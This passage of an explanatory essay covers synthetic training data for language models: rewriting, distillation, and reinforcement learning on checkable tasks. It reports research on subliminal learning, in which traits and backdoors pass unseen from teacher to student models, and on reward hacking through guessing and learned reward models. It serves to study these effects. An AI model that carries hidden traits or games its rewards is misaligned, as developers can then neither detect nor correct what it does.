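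A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH outscored two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs from the web, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended tasks. All three used about the same amount of training computation. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't answer in the right format at first, so the researchers gave them some extra training on conversations and exam questions. They still had far less practice at answering questions than SYNTH provides, and both remained at chance on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, so I would not attribute the whole gap to better knowledge.

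The corpus is also narrow, because expanding the text a thousandfold did not widen its range of subjects. The model did much worse than web-trained models of similar size on benchmarks that test broad knowledge, such as ARC-Challenge. A larger SYNTH model declined to answer about 20% of questions on subjects covered by its seed articles and 67% on other subjects, where its precision fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7% of the questions on those other subjects and kept a precision of 81%.

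SYNTH also depends on stronger models, which were themselves trained on human text. Both helper models were trained on the outputs of a frontier model, and the one that generates questions started as a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. If helpers of that size generated all 80 billion tokens, the generation alone took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, more than three times as many as training the 600-million-parameter model. The comparison at equal computation doesn't count these operations.

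Large developers keep the human text and add rewrites to it. According to *It's All Training*, recent models from MiniMax, Moonshot and NVIDIA all rely on some form of rewriting.

### Distillation

SYNTH is close to distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In distillation the content is the teacher's own answers, so the teacher needs knowledge or abilities that the student lacks. A rewriter takes its content from a document, so it doesn't need to be stronger than the model being trained.

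The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to transfer abilities from R1, a large model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, to smaller "student" models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students reasoned better than the existing instruction-tuned versions of the same small models. The students based on Alibaba's Qwen models range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and *AraReasoner* (2025) reports that the largest beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter student needed only 800,000 curated examples, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025). A developer could instead apply reinforcement learning directly to a small model, but that method can only reward solutions the model produces itself, and a weak model solves few hard problems. Distillation avoids this limit by training the small model on solutions the larger model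 has already worked out.

The common objection that distillation only spreads ability and cannot extend it is roughly right about students that train only on a teacher's unfiltered answers, but too strong as a general rule. R1's students fit the objection, since their new ability came from R1's reinforcement learning. But the models that Roberts and colleagues trained surpassed the models that wrote part of their training text, because they also learned from the human originals and in some cases were larger or trained for longer. A student can also surpass its teacher if someone first removes the teacher's mistakes, though that requires some way to recognise them.

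Distillation eases the data wall most for developers who are behind the leader. It greatly reduces the amount of text a smaller developer needs, because another developer has already trained on the rest. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can learn a teacher model's traits from its outputs, as well as facts about the world. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case of this that they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy was then more likely than the original to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect also appeared when the training data was code or written-out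 reasoning, but it required a teacher and student that shared a base model or behaved very similarly to begin with.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism for subliminal learning in which an instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher model's internal activations. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, and the student learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar vector. Removing the vector from the student eliminated nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) also passed to the student.

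However, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training only a small set of parameters added to the model. In one test, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to about 13% when the researchers left out the standing instruction that had preceded every training example. When they trained all the parameters, the effect vanished. It is unclear whether this holds for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

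A trait can also persist beyond the first student model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls and passed the preference down through ten generations, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the untouched base model never did in 300 attempts. These were favourable cases, as the researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their outputs passed the filter. Without the standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations still leaned towards the teacher's, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the trait.

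These experiments all involve fine-tuning on one teacher's outputs, so they are weak evidence about pre-training on rewrites mixed with human text. They are more relevant to developers who distil a new model from an older one with the same base, because the new model may acquire an unwanted trait even if every mention of that trait is removed from the older model's outputs.

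## Self-play and reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked

A developer with no stronger model to distil can instead have its own model attempt problems and keep the attempts that pass a verifier. A verifier is anything outside the model that can test an answer, such as a proof checker, a program's test suite or the rules of a game. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model receives a reward when the verifier accepts its answer, and training makes similar answers more likely. In self-play, the model also sets the problems or acts as its own opponent. The chains that ended in model collapse also trained on a model's own output, but they had no verifier to separate good output from bad.

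### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time. About 90% of its sampled answers are wrong, so training on all of them would mostly reinforce the errors. But if the model makes 16 independent attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, and a perfect verifier will identify any correct answer. Learning that a particular answer from this model is correct provides $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information. This is consistent with the theorem that processing a text cannot add information about the world, because the verifier either uses something outside the text, such as an answer key, or does computation that the model had not done.

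Real verifiers make mistakes. If a model is right with probability $s$, and the verifier passes every correct answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{s}{s+f(1-s)}$$

With $f$ at 5%, this share is 69% for a model that is right 10% of the time, but only 17% for a model that is right 1% of the time. So a verifier that works well on moderately hard problems can be nearly useless on very hard ones, where new training data would help most.

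AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, started with random moves, played against itself and learned from the results. The rules determine the winner without error, so there were no false acceptances. Its opponent was always about as strong as the program itself, so it won about as often as it lost throughout training and never had a low success rate. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero used no human data and still reached superhuman strength.

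Language models cannot start from nothing in this way. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that there are far more possible texts than possible moves in Go, so a model that wrote at random would almost never earn a reward. Training has to begin with a model that already writes sensible answers, which developers get by pre-training on human text.

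### How good the verifier has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues measured the effect of a verifier on a task with known answers. They used 200,000 examples to train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to find the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, a problem in linear algebra. The model's answers were within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. It could often produce a correct answer without being able to pick it out. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

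Feng and colleagues then had this model generate up to 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, and trained new models on them from scratch. Without a verifier, even a model trained on all 10 million was worse than the one that generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that let some wrong answers through. With 10 million examples, the new model outperformed its generator once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. At that point, by the formula above, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct.

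Their theory is stricter. For a task with two possible labels and unlimited generated data, they prove that the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and perfectly wrong if it is above. Here $\phi$ is the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The threshold is the point at which half of the accepted labels are correct. For a verifier that passes every correct label and 5% of the wrong ones, $p_\star$ is about 95%, so a generator with a 90% error rate is good enough and one with a 99% error rate is not. The eigenvalue task was probably more forgiving because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels every error points the same way.

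A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that most resembled the human ones produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. This doesn't help a developer who is short of human text, because the selection requires the human summaries that the generated ones are meant to replace. Selection by Llama-3, which writes better summaries, gave about the same result as random selection. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better, perhaps because this favoured easy examples.

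### Three systems and the human data behind them

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning and no worked solutions. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. Simple rules compared its final answers in mathematics with reference answers, and a compiler ran its programs against test cases. The training method scores each answer relative to the other 15:

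$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward. If one answer in 16 is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one scores about 3.9 and the others about −0.26. Training then makes the correct answer much more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

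Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches.

R1-Zero still depended on human text because it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pre-trained on trillions of tokens. Its reinforcement learning also required questions with known answers or tests. The paper lists about 80,000 for reasoning, though the amount of training it reports implies around 208,000. The reinforcement learning stage used very little human text. The 26,000 mathematics problems average 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens in total.

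AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the system converted problems into 80 million formal statements and then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning. A version of Google's Gemini model translated these statements from about a million problems in ordinary language, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. The system can still learn from proving a mistranslated problem, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written.

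At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems, earning a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the competition. Its human data was the original million problems and the text used to train Gemini. Gemini greatly expanded the problem set by producing eighty formal statements per problem, but it made them from problems that people had thought worth posing.

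Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human questions as well. Their model writes short Python programs with inputs, and a computer runs each program to obtain the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running code is enough to check all three kinds of answer. When the model sets a task, its reward is one minus its average success rate at solving that task, or zero if it always fails or always succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for tasks it solves only occasionally.

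The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained for coding. The model's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, even though the method trained it only on coding tasks.

"Zero data" describes only the last stage of training, since Alibaba had pre-trained the starting model on human text and code. Models that other teams trained on human mathematics problems did better in mathematics, averaging up to 45.8. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size already scored 37.0 in mathematics, which suggests that much of the improvement came from drawing out ability the starting model already had. The gain was much smaller for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose mathematics average rose from 3.4 to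 6.8.

### Does the training add ability?

Yue and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Absolute Zero*, argue that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly helps a model find answers it could already reach by trying many times. If so, it cannot take a model much beyond what it learned in pre-training, and the data wall still limits how capable models can become.

They test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. To estimate it for a problem, researchers collect $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

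$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ include a correct one. If 2 answers out of 16 are correct, for example, pass@4 is 45%.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
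|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy on a single attempt rose sharply, but given 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. With repeated attempts at the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a trained model solved 19, while the untrained one solved those 19 and four more. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest AIME problems and found valid solutions from the untrained model for five of the six they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck. Distillation, by contrast, increased the share of problems solved at every number of attempts they tested.

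The model's answers also became less varied during training, which resembles the loss of rare cases in model collapse. Raising the temperature to restore variety recovered only part of the lost coverage.

This is good evidence that the training added little ability in these experiments, but weaker evidence that it must narrow what a model can do. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the model may have overfitted to a small set of problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three ended with a slightly higher pass@256 on new problems than the untrained model.

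Even if training only makes existing answers more likely, the practical effect can be large. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. At 9.9% per step, the chance of completing the task is about 1 in 11 billion, and at 42.5% it is about 1 in 5,000. At the higher rate, but not the lower one, a developer could find successes by sampling repeatedly and checking the results with a verifier, then train on them. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would eventually contain the right answer, so the set of answers a model "could already reach" depends on how many attempts it gets.

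Longer training has given more encouraging results. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They reported higher pass@k than the starting model achieved, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. However, the starting model had already been distilled from R1.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the most convincing explanation of the disagreement, because they controlled all of their models' training data. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems in this range raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Reinforcement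 learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems harder than any in pre-training. They counted an answer as correct only if its intermediate steps were also correct. On this account, reinforcement learning produces little new ability on the usual mathematics and coding benchmarks because pre-training already covers them well.

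*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes the claim that the base model sets the limit. Its argument concerns training with a curriculum, in which the choice or order of tasks guides what the model learns.

But Zhang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could not make up for a subject missing from pre-training. When they changed the setting of the word problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, the models' skills carried over only if pre-training had included some simple problems in the new setting. A share of 0.1% of the pre-training data was too little, but 1% was enough. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which could be hard to find for a subject few people write about.

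### What limits the method

The computation needed per useful example rises quickly as tasks get harder. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs ten attempts on average for each correct answer, and at 0.1% it needs a thousand. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero's training, a model with a 1% success rate finds a correct answer to only 15% of questions, and the computation used on the rest is mostly wasted. DAPO, one of the algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested, keeps sampling to get around this problem, but it needed three to six times as many answers per batch as the others.

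Checking each answer also gives the model little outside information. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, but each check of whether an answer is correct provides at most one bit. All the results together would fit in less than a megabyte. The model can learn more than that from the computation it does while searching for answers, but the shortage of outside information helps to explain why such training works best when pre-training has already supplied most of the ability.

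A model can also earn rewards without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. On multiple-choice questions, it can do this by guessing. If a model knows the answers to 10% of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, only 31% of its rewarded answers reflect knowledge. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. Zhang and colleagues reduced reward hacking by rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer, but they could do this because they had generated the problems and knew every step. Even a complete mathematical proof is hard to check automatically if it is written in ordinary language, so DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data.

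Most writing can't be checked by a rule. Developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, but these preferences are subjective, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking. It used them to make R1 more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use led to reward hacking.

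Good verifiers often depend on human work too. To build tests for 7,655 competition programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write candidate test cases. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed errors. A new field would need its own supply of solved problems, or some other way to tell success from failure.

Machine-learning research is one field outside pure mathematics and ordinary coding where an experiment can test a model's ideas. Yang describes an automated system that carries out research ideas proposed by language models, so that the models can search through more learning algorithms than people could try by hand. Each experiment can take far more computing power than checking a sum. In medicine or the social sciences, an experiment may also take months and involve people, and extra computing power would not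 bring the results much sooner.
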